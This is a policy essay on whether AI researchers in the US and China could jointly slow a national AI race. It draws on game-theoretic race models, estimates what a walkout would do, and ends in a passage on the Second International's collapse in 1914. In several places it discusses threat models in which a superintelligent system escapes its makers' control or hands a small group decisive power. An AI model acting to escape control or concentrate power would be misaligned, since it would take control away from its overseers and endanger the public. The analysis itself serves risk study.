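# Can cross-border solidarity among AI researchers restrain a national AI race?

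## Who could restrain the race, and how governments describe it

A national AI race is a contest in which governments treat leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national power and judge their own pace by a rival's. The main contestants are the United States and China. Many AI researchers in both countries say they share concerns about the safety of the most advanced systems. Could they together slow or limit what their governments are doing? They would need cross-border solidarity, which means working with colleagues in a rival country toward a shared aim and accepting some loss to themselves or their own side. Europe's workers' parties faced a similar question in 1914, as did nuclear physicists after 1945.

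In 2026, some of the people leading AI development asked for it to slow down. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government in July to help "pace" the industry. In September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. President Donald Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Chinese leaders use softer words abroad, but the State Council's 2017 AI plan set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

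### Who makes frontier AI, and who controls what they need

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are perhaps a dozen, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the US and ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in China. The US and Chinese companies are close rivals. Hajdari cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best US model in March 2026 scored only 2.7% above the best Chinese one.

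The people who design and train these models probably number in the thousands, and many of them work outside the country where they grew up. The think tank MacroPolo found that among leading researchers at US institutions in 2022, slightly more had taken their first degree in China (38%) than in the United States (37%). That count is four years old and covers universities as well as companies. Still, it suggests that American laboratories rely partly on researchers educated in the country they are supposed to be racing against.

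Working abroad also makes protest riskier. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B work visa who resigns generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. The engineer may therefore risk losing a home as well as the salary that a citizen would risk.

Companies and states control almost everything else that frontier AI needs. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's finding that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The American company Nvidia designs about 90% of the specialised chips, and the US government decides who may buy the best of them. Governments also issue visas and grant permits for data centres and power plants. In China, models must pass a government safety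 and content review before release. Researchers have only their labour, their reputation as experts and their professional institutions.

### Three routes to restraint, and a test for each

Restraint means a change that an outsider can observe: slower development, refusal of a particular use, or a limit that a company or state accepts. A statement alone does not count. This standard rules out most of what people cite as progress.

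Refusal means withholding labour or results by resigning, striking, boycotting or not publishing. Its effect depends on how easily an employer or state can replace those who refuse, with other people or with AI. If staff walk out and the employer cannot quickly find others who can do the work, the project is delayed or management agrees to a limit to get them back. Success would be a late model, a cancelled project or an abandoned military contract. If a competitor then takes the same contract, the protesters have changed what their company does but not what the state does.

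The US government has already taken steps that make such a substitution easier. Tanner and colleagues describe a national security memorandum of June 2026 that orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. It also proposes a reserve of private-sector AI specialists for national security work.

Persuasion means using expert standing to change what employers or governments decide. For it to work, researchers must first agree on what is dangerous and then tell officials on both sides, who change course, perhaps because each government knows its rival is hearing the same advice. Some of the expert collaboration this requires already exists. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, and its senior advisers included two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. But the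 report makes no policy recommendations, and it lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated members of its expert panel.

Persuasion would count as successful if a decision, such as a licensing requirement or a cancelled programme, could be traced back to expert advice. Often it can't be. In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li argues that joint US-Chinese research on AI governance grew while official cooperation collapsed. Yet the Americans who take part in Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, whose results may reach their governments) move in largely separate circles from the analysts who brief Congress. Researchers in China are closer to the state, which makes it easier for them to get a hearing from officials but also makes foreigners trust them less.

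Professional rules are conditions that a society, journal or conference sets for membership, publication or conduct. Researchers accept them for the career benefits, and if enough do, practice can change even inside companies that never agreed to the rules. The rules would succeed if they led members to decline or alter work, or if a company wrote them into its own procedures. A code of ethics that nobody enforces would not count as success. The usual penalty is exclusion, which matters little to an engineer whose employer keeps its best work secret anyway.

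Under all three routes, a limit on one government restrains the race only if its rival does not use the opening to pull ahead.

A recent case shows how the test works. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both armed forces wrote that into their procedures, it would clearly be restraint. So far it is an official's account of a conversation, and China's own record of the meeting adds little, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). To count as a success for researchers, the agreement would also need some link to what they had advised.

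### How Washington describes the contest

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025 under the words "Winning the Race", is the plainest official account of the AI race. Its introduction places the country "in a race to achieve global dominance" and compares the task to the space race. Officials reasoned that whichever country has the largest AI ecosystem (its companies, models, chips and users) will set the world's technical standards and collect the economic and military gains. They promised to cut regulation, speed up permits for data centres and chip factories, tighten controls on chip exports and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The web version adds the aim of stopping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment".

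One of the plan's lesser-known recommendations matters more here than the slogans. It calls for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare AI adoption in American security institutions with adoption by competitors and adversaries, and then adjust. This would make it routine for the government to judge its pace by a rival's, which is the second half of the definition of a race.

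The plan also proposes spending on methods to understand and control AI systems, and testing advanced models for national security risks. Researchers who want more of this safety work can quote the government's own plan, but nothing in its introduction supports going slower.

Later statements took the same position. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, and states that it does not create compulsory licensing. In July Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to promote American AI products and to describe attempts to build rival systems from scratch as a waste.

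At the UN on 22 September, Trump repeated his view that AI safety warnings are a hoax and said he would not "stifle growth", according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). Four days later, after a summit with Xi, he ruled out working with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as reported in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

Yet Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed at the same summit to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, using the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the agreement as one about safety. In November Trump went further and said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal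 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The first of the "Top Priorities" on the White House website was "Lead the World in SI" when the White House posted *ICYMI* (2026), a summary of Trump's interview from Shenzhen.

American officials seem to see no contradiction between wanting safeguards and wanting to stay ahead of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that he wanted "some guardrails" and, in the same remarks, called losing the edge to China a national security threat. At least for now, officials in Washington listen to experts who propose safeguards only if those safeguards would not reduce the American lead.

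### How Beijing describes it

Xi gave his fullest public account of AI in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI gathering. The word "race" does not appear in the official English text of the speech (Xi 2026, *Full text*). He said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and urged countries to coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards. He also asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", almost certainly a complaint about American chip controls. He said AI must always stay under human control and called for measures "to forestall loss of control".

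In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identifies this as Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She doubts that it shows much about what worries him. "Controllable" has long been used in Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A foreign safety researcher and a Chinese industrial planner could therefore approve of the same sentence for different reasons. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Chinese officials' attitude has really changed, but only recently. They treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, and gave it more attention as those models neared the frontier.

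At the conference, twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, also signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai. The United States, Britain and the European Union did not sign. Despite its name, WAICO has little to do with restraint. According to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), it aims to help poorer countries accelerate AI development, with respect for national sovereignty. One sentence in the statement asks the world's leading AI companies to proceed "with prudence", but most of its fifteen points are about spreading AI faster. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology.

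Self-reliance and leadership are more prominent in texts for a domestic audience. The main examples are the 2017 plan and the official account of a Politburo study session in April 2025, where Xi called for self-reliance in AI and for breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software. The division is not strict. In Shanghai Xi also boasted of smart-economy industries worth at least a trillion yuan and wished for AI to gallop "with both speed and stability". Conversely, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay in November 2026 warning that AI able to improve itself very rapidly might threaten human survival. The essay, as jacquesthibs points out, did not call for slowing down, and neither did Xi.

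### Does the word "race" describe the facts or help to create them?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished an actual race from talk of one and argued that both are dangerous. Competitors in a real race have reason to cut corners on safety. Talk alone can start a race, because a government that believes its rival is racing will start racing too. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He argued that the evidence that China was racing to build it was thin, and that American claims of a Chinese race could prompt China to start one.

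Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes the reasoning that makes this dispute matter in practice: America must slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The argument depends on the claim that China will not slow down, which Thompson has often heard from people who began by saying they were not experts on China. An official in Beijing could make the same argument about America. If both sides reason this way, neither will slow down, even if each was wrong about the other at the start.

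There is a good case that "race" is accurate. The United States has declared a race in an official document, and the leading American and Chinese models are nearly equal in capability. Part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is also out of date. Observers long held that Chinese laboratories were not seriously pursuing human-level AI, but jacquesthibs judges that Chinese companies believe in it, though not yet in superintelligence, and reports that Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The Chinese government's aims are less clear. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, argues that the two countries are not in the same contest.

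"Race" therefore describes American policy since 2025 well, because the government adopted the word and acts on it. In China, it describes the companies better each year but the state's intentions only loosely. Because those intentions are uncertain, researchers with colleagues in both countries may be able to help without a strike or boycott, by finding out whether the other side would slow down.

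### What kind of evidence could settle the matter

Game theory can show under what conditions joint refusal or joint advice would be rational, but not whether those conditions hold. Historical cases show what happened when the labour movement tried to stop wars and isolate regimes, when scientists halted research or advised rival governments together, and when the members of professional bodies came from countries in conflict. Publication records and surveys measure how closely AI researchers are connected now and what they believe. The most direct evidence is what those researchers have already done together, but it covers only a few years.

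The historical cases need to be read with care. The record favours famous ones, since a boycott that failed within a week leaves few documents. Causes are also hard to separate, because a government that stopped a weapons programme after scientists objected may have done so to save money. Nuclear physicists worked mostly for states, whereas frontier AI comes from companies that compete with one another at home and abroad. Unlike the wartime physicists, AI researchers also face the prospect of automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of developing the next AI systems. Every step towards it weakens researchers' threat to walk out, so a strike that would have worked in 2023 might not work in 2027.

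## What theory says about joint refusal and joint persuasion

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company decides the race is dangerous and resigns. The engineer gives up a salary and perhaps a visa. The race slows by too little for anyone to notice, and any gain in safety goes to everyone, including the colleagues who stayed. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each bears the full burden of acting but benefits from the result whether or not they act. Olson thought small groups manage better because others notice when a member doesn't take part. Large groups usually need what he called selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member takes part. Examples include strike pay and a conference ban on people who break its rules.

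Thousands of people build frontier models, which by Olson's reasoning is too many to act together out of goodwill alone. But a few dozen senior researchers in each company probably matter far more than the rest, and a group that small can keep track of who has joined. Researchers in China would have to solve the same problem separately. Even if both groups succeeded, each government would still have to decide whether to keep racing, and might hold back only if it expected the other to.

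### When trust is enough

In this model, the United States and China each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. The payoffs below are imaginary. They give the value of each outcome to the side making the choice, and higher is better.

| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each side would most like both to hold back, but holding back alone is the worst outcome, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let p be the probability a side assigns to the other holding back. The expected payoff from holding back is then 4p, and the expected payoff from racing is 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better only if p is above two thirds. A government that thinks its rival has an even chance of holding back will therefore race, even though it would prefer that neither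 did. This is an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

If racing alone yields 5 instead of 3, racing beats restraint by one point when the rival holds back and by two when the rival races. No level of trust in the rival can then make restraint the better choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 2 each, though both would get 4 if they held back.

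A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters a great deal in the assurance game. Suppose Washington learns privately that Beijing prefers joint restraint. If Beijing doesn't realise that Washington knows this, it may still race because it expects Washington to race, and Washington has to allow for that. A public joint announcement would remove several layers of doubt at once, but a confidential survey of researchers in both countries would not. Even a public announcement doesn't guarantee restraint, because a side that expects the other to race does best by racing too. Europe's socialist parties may have been in this position in 1914, when none could be sure that workers across the border would also refuse to fight.

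Common knowledge does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because each side would only learn for certain that the other gains by racing against a rival that holds back. For both to hold back, something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty of more than one point for racing alone or a new belief about how dangerous racing is.

### Which game the AI race resembles

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the pessimistic answer in 2024. He wrote that a side that fell months behind might never catch up, so both sides would be too tempted to break out of any arms control agreement, making it extremely unstable. In the terms above, each side does better by racing while the other holds back than by joint restraint.

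*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows when that would be true. In its model, two equal countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work, gets a payoff A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than a half, of coming first.

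Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in an assurance game. For example, if coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the cautious country has a one-in-four chance of winning, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so restraint can hold only if leaders put the cost of the danger above 2. A mutual race is stable in either case, because once one country accelerates, both bear the danger, and staying cautious only lowers the other's chance of winning.

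Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. The threat of a future race can then keep both at the baseline, provided the slower path brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. This restraint should weaken as governments come to believe AGI is close.

In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), whether leaders race or pause depends partly on how bad they think the danger is. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in the model, and pausing carries none. The paper's formulas give two thresholds for equally capable rivals in a winner-takes-all contest who are fairly sure of what superintelligence requires. Both race if they think losing control of superintelligence is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance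 game. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar result with fewer assumptions. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to turn the race into an assurance game. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the chance has to be above 50%. People who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about whether a treaty is possible, because they value winning differently. One reader objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to save him from dying of old age might value winning very highly.

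Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing defeats its own purpose. Americans who want to race to superintelligence assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are right, Beijing would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before it was finished. A system able to defeat the great powers' armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Losing control would be more likely if the system's abilities grew very fast, which would have to happen for one country to get decisively ahead. Even a controllable system could give the few people running it enough power to end American democracy.

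States that understood all this would prefer that nobody built it. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even patchy verification could be enough.

The argument can persuade only people who accept its premises. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the dominant view in Washington favoured a general technological lead, not a rush to build superintelligence. Trump's talk of "super intelligence" does not show otherwise, since he means AI in general. Katzke and Futerman also think arms control for all AI is unlikely to work, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence, which they expect to need enormous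 data centres that a rival could easily observe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing but are less confident about what rivals can see. They note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

In all these models, the answer depends on how leaders weigh the disaster against the prize, which nobody has measured. Trump's public statements suggest that he values the prize highly and gives the danger little weight. As long as that is so, assurances from Chinese colleagues will not change American policy, and researchers would first have to persuade officials that the danger is real. Roussel and colleagues think governments are already becoming convinced, but their main American evidence is President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked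 in January 2025.

### What rivalry does to safety

A race can also be more or less dangerous while it lasts. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. Enmity, also from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds losing, and at 1 the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

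If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative. Here μ is the highest possible capability, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. With full enmity and μ equal to 1, two teams run a 50% risk and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. But making everyone's capabilities public raises the risk for two teams at full enmity from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a close competitor cuts safety to stay ahead.

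This is a problem for researchers who hope that openness will build trust. They need to share their side's intentions to reassure the other side, but if they also reveal how close their side is to winning, they may speed up the race. Friendship between researchers also would not lower enmity in the relevant sense unless the people who decide on safety shared that friendship. In a small laboratory those people may be researchers, but in a national race they are more likely to be executives and officials.

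*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A disaster would harm both. When enmity is moderate, or the lagging state has little capability, that state waits until it has caught up. When enmity is high and the gap is smaller, it cuts corners on safety in the hope of overtaking, so the shared risk falls if it draws level. Safety research can also backfire in this model. If both states are avoiding the most dangerous version of a technology, a partial improvement in its safety may tempt them to use it. A researcher who shares a partial solution with a rival country could therefore do harm.

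### What a walkout would do

None of these models includes the staff a country needs to race, so the effect of refusal has to be calculated separately. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of research is proportional to the number of staff raised to the power 0.4, so that each extra person helps less than the last. This exponent is assumed, not measured. If a fifth of the staff leave and nobody replaces them, the pace falls by about 8.5% (0.8^0.4 ≈ 0.915), and a twelve-month project takes about thirteen months.

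Now suppose AI does so much of the work that the exponent falls to 0.1. The same walkout slows research by about 2%, and the project finishes about eight days late. To slow research by a quarter, about half the staff would have to leave in the first case and 94% in the second. The second case is worth considering because companies already use AI for a growing share of their research.

The real effect could be smaller or larger. With the exponent at 0.4, an employer that quickly replaced half of those who left would cut the slowdown to about 4%. If everyone who left joined a competitor in the same country, the national pace might hardly change. But the formula treats all staff as equally useful, so it would greatly understate the loss if the fifth who left included the heads of the most important teams.

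If researchers quit in only one of two countries that had been moving at the same speed, an 8.5% slowdown would set that country back about a month each year. A three-month lead would be gone in about three years, or about eleven at the lower exponent. Automation therefore makes a walkout both less effective and less harmful to the country where it happens. If researchers in both countries quit in equal proportion, the gap stays about the same and both countries progress more slowly.

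The usual objection to unilateral refusal, that it helps China, is therefore correct, though how much it helps depends on how replaceable the people who refuse are. It is much less clear whether refusal makes the world more dangerous. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a shrinking gap lowers the shared risk between bitter rivals and raises it between moderate ones. Refusal may also do little to restrain a rival government. If Beijing sees engineers walk out of American companies, it learns that those companies are weaker but not that Washington has chosen restraint, so it has little new reason to slow down.

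To avoid acting alone, researchers in each country might pledge to stop a certain kind of work only if a stated number of people in the other country did the same. Katzke and Futerman discuss conditional commitments between states, which would in principle make the assurance game much easier to solve. A pledge between groups of employees would be harder to check, and neither group could bind its government.

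A threat to leave can also work before anyone goes, if management gives way. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, assessed AI workers' bargaining power using five factors from research on trade unions, and found four in their favour. AI companies' products needed constant maintenance, and many served consumers, whose opinion mattered to management. The companies relied on skilled people and could not run on a skeleton crew. Demand for these workers exceeded supply. They also seemed willing to act: in a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall. The fifth factor, the structure of bargaining, did not favour them, because few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

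That assessment is almost seven years old and mainly concerns the United States and Europe. Belfield expected more graduates to enter the field, which might weaken workers' position, but did not consider that AI systems could replace workers. If AI systems can do the work, a very small staff may be enough after all. Military contracts also make a company less dependent on consumer opinion.

Belfield also described American employees as veto players, people whose agreement is necessary for a change. On this view, the government could not bring AI companies into work on autonomous weapons unless both managers and staff accepted it. But the government can turn to another company, so blocking the work would require staff at every company able to do it to refuse.

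Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that AI researchers and engineers are geopolitical actors in their own right. Reis starts from the theory that states often gain more by relying on powerful companies than by restraining them. The United States, for example, chose to use its dominance of internet traffic for surveillance rather than regulate the internet with other countries. If governments have the same incentive with AI, regulation alone will not be enough, and the people who design the systems matter because their choices shape what gets built. Reis suggests working with these workers to develop tools for thinking about which states' interests their employer serves and how they might resist.

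Reis proposes this without testing whether reflection leads people to refuse anything, and accepts that resistance has apparently declined in recent years. The premise could also support the opposite conclusion, because a government that depends on a company for national power has a strong reason to stop the company's employees from interrupting the work.

### How experts might change a government's mind

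Joint persuasion can work even if researchers are replaceable. The main theory of it comes from the political scientist Peter Haas, who in 1992 described "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share causal beliefs, standards of proof and a policy aim. Leaders who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their interests require, so they turn to experts. If experts in rival countries agree, both governments may come to see the problem the same way. In game-theory terms, the experts change the payoffs that leaders believe they face.

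Katzke and Futerman give an example in which expert advice could matter. American leaders believe that if they build superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If they don't, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider just as bad. They build it, because 10 is less than 20. Experts could reverse that decision by convincing them that the chance of losing control is really 25%, or that the chance of China going ahead is only 5%. Technical knowledge might be enough to support the first claim, but the second would require reliable contacts in China.

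In 2013 the political scientist Mai'a Cross identified five conditions that make experts more persuasive. Belfield applied them to AI researchers in 2020 and thought they were mostly present.

| Cross's condition | Belfield's judgement in 2020 |
|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and prominent | Yes, and likely to remain so |
| Experts can reach decision-makers and understand them | Yes, in both companies and governments |
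| Good data exist, and the experts' aims fit existing institutions | Mostly, though nobody had data on the human cost of autonomous weapons |
| Experts act early, or while the issue is still technical | Yes, but the chance was shrinking |
| Experts are credible and more united than their opponents | So far, but unity might not last, especially over military work |

The fourth condition has deteriorated most. Belfield warned that AI might become entangled with wider political beliefs, and it has. Officials can no longer settle it quietly as a technical matter with advice from experts. Company heads, at least, still have good access to officials. But when the experts with access disagree, an official can choose whichever advice is most convenient.

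Even a persuaded leader needs support at home. Robert Putnam's 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the domestic legislators, parties, agencies and companies whose support the deal needs. Putnam called the set of deals that would win enough domestic support a country's win-set. An agreement is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

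Researchers could enlarge a win-set by telling legislators or the public that a limit was safe to accept, while colleagues abroad did the same. They might fail at home even if they convinced both presidents. Roussel and colleagues' model leaves out this possibility because it treats each country as a single rational actor, which they name as a weakness. In the United States, a governing party may reject a limit that would serve the country in the long run because it has an election to win.

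### If one government represses dissent

Much of this theory assumes that people can say what they think and leave a job they object to. Both carry some risk for a foreign engineer in the United States and are much more dangerous in China, where the state bans independent trade unions and punishes organised opposition. Parts of the theory may therefore not apply.

Neither the assurance game nor Katzke and Futerman's reasoning about the dangers of a race requires either country to be democratic. A government that jails its critics can still prefer joint restraint, because it too could lose control of an AI system or suffer in a war.

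Joint refusal faces much greater obstacles. The state can impose Olson's selective incentives in reverse, by punishing those who take part and rewarding those who stay at work. If only researchers in the freer country can walk out, their refusal will be one-sided however much their colleagues abroad agree with them. Nor can they be sure how many colleagues do agree, because silence in Beijing might mean support for the government, fear, or a lack of interest.

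Beijing also has better evidence than Washington, because it can read about American companies' internal disputes in the newspapers, while Washington has to guess at Chinese ones. Suppose, in the first game above, that Beijing comes to see a 90% chance of American restraint, while Washington sees only a 50% chance of Chinese restraint. Beijing is above the two-thirds threshold and would hold back. Washington is below it and races, although both would have preferred joint restraint. Chinese secrecy has then prevented an agreement that Beijing wanted. Beijing therefore has a reason to let outsiders see more if the game really is one of assurance, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

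Katzke and Futerman include whistleblowers among the ways to verify an agreement. If a country imprisons people for speaking out, other governments would have to rely more on satellites, outside auditors and monitoring equipment built into chips to verify its compliance.

Joint persuasion is more promising than joint refusal, because an expert who is close to the state can advise it in private, even if that closeness makes people abroad trust the expert less. American officials would be right to treat a Chinese scientist's warning that Beijing has allowed as poor evidence of what the scientist believes. But the warning may reliably show what the government is willing to consider, which matters more to a rival deciding whether to hold back.

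By Putnam's reasoning, a leader who faces little organised opposition can accept a wider range of agreements. Such a leader can also abandon an agreement more easily, since nobody at home can hold the leader to it.

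## Labour internationalism: the collapse of 1914 and the boycotts that held

The Second International, founded in 1889, was a federation of socialist and labour parties that promised to oppose war together. Haupt (1972) writes in *Socialism and the Great War* that its leaders believed they could mobilise five million organised workers, and supporters put it forward for the Nobel Peace Prize in 1913. In 1914, most of its larger parties in the warring countries backed their own governments. Boycotts by much smaller groups of workers have since stopped particular ships and engines.

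### What the parties had promised

The International had little power over its members. European History Online's *The Socialist International* describes it as a loose affiliation of independent national parties, whose debates set standards for ideal socialist conduct but had little effect on what the parties did at home.

Delegates at the 1907 Stuttgart congress considered four draft resolutions on war, according to the Marxists Internet Archive's *Stuttgart Congress, August 18–24, 1907*. August Bebel of the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) condemned militarism without saying what workers should do if war threatened. Jean Jaurès and Édouard Vaillant, for the French majority, wanted a general strike. Gustave Hervé wanted insurrection and military disobedience. Jules Guesde, for the French minority, thought the ordinary fight for socialism was enough.

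All of them could vote for the final text because it left the choice of action open. It said the International "cannot lay down rigid formulas". If war threatened, each party had to do all it could to prevent it, by whatever means it thought most effective. If war came anyway, the parties had to work for a quick end and use the crisis to bring down capitalism.

The resolution also gave socialist members of parliament a more specific duty not to vote money for armaments. But it approved of national defence by a citizen army, so a party that believed its country was under attack could cite it to justify fighting. It set no penalty for a party that ignored it.

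At the Copenhagen congress in 1910, Keir Hardie of Britain and Vaillant proposed an amendment that called the general strike a "particularly effective" way to prevent war, especially in the industries that made and moved weapons. The general strike had been on the agenda of every congress since 1891, as the historian Morris notes. The commission on militarism rejected the amendment by 131 votes to 51, according to the Marxists Internet Archive's *Copenhagen Congress, August 28–September 3, 1910*. To avoid a public quarrel, the congress then sent it for study to the International Socialist Bureau, the permanent office in Brussels. A separate resolution left the "manner and moment" of any action to the national parties. Haupt found little interest in the proposal among trade unions, which answered eight of the hundreds of questionnaires they received about it.

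An emergency congress met at Basel in November 1912, during the First Balkan War. Its manifesto, printed in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Basel Congress, November 24–25, 1912*, repeated the Stuttgart formula but gave some parties specific tasks. Socialists in Austria-Hungary were to go on preventing an attack on Serbia. Workers in Germany, France and Britain were to demand that their governments stay out of the Balkans. The manifesto also warned rulers that war would be disastrous for them.

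Several historians cited in *‘Marxists of Strict Observance’?* (Mulholland, 2015) think such warnings were partly bluff, and that socialists and syndicalists exaggerated their readiness to act in order to frighten governments. Haupt believes the mass demonstrations of 1912 did influence governments. Such a bluff can work more than once, provided the government never finds out what its opponents have prepared.

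In July 1914 the French party voted, by 1,690 to 1,174, for a general strike that would be "simultaneous and internationally organized". Guesde objected that the strike would be most complete where workers were best organised, so the country with the strongest labour movement would lose the war. He called that high treason against socialism. Jaurès answered that this was why the strike had to happen everywhere at once, and before war began. But a German strike needed the trade unions, and their leader, Carl Legien, firmly opposed the idea. A congress in Vienna that August was supposed to settle the matter, but it never met.

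### From Brussels to the war credits

Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July, while many socialist leaders were on holiday, and declared war five days later. The International's leaders met in Brussels on 29 July. Victor Adler told them that his Austrian party, which had been given the most urgent task at Basel, could do nothing. The others found this much too gloomy. The British delegate promised that his country's workers would follow the International's instructions to the last detail. Hugo Haase, co-chairman of the SPD, said his party would do its duty, without specifying what it would do.

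Haupt's account shows that such assurances were unreliable. Haase told the closed meeting that afternoon that Germany must intervene if Russia did, then told a huge public rally that evening that Germany must not intervene even if Russia did. The delegates moved the congress to Paris and brought it forward to 9 August. Karl Kautsky, the SPD's leading theorist, was later surprised that nobody had asked what to do if war broke out before then.

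On the same day, Albert Südekum, an SPD deputy on the party's right wing, wrote to the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that the party planned no strike or sabotage. Haupt could not establish whether Haase knew of this.

On 31 July a French nationalist shot Jaurès dead in a Paris café. That evening the CGT, France's main trade union federation, gave up the idea of a general strike. A few hours later the interior minister told local officials not to arrest the 3,000 to 4,000 militants on the *Carnet B*, the list of people the police were to detain if France mobilised. He judged that the government could rely on the militants. France and Germany both mobilised on 1 August.

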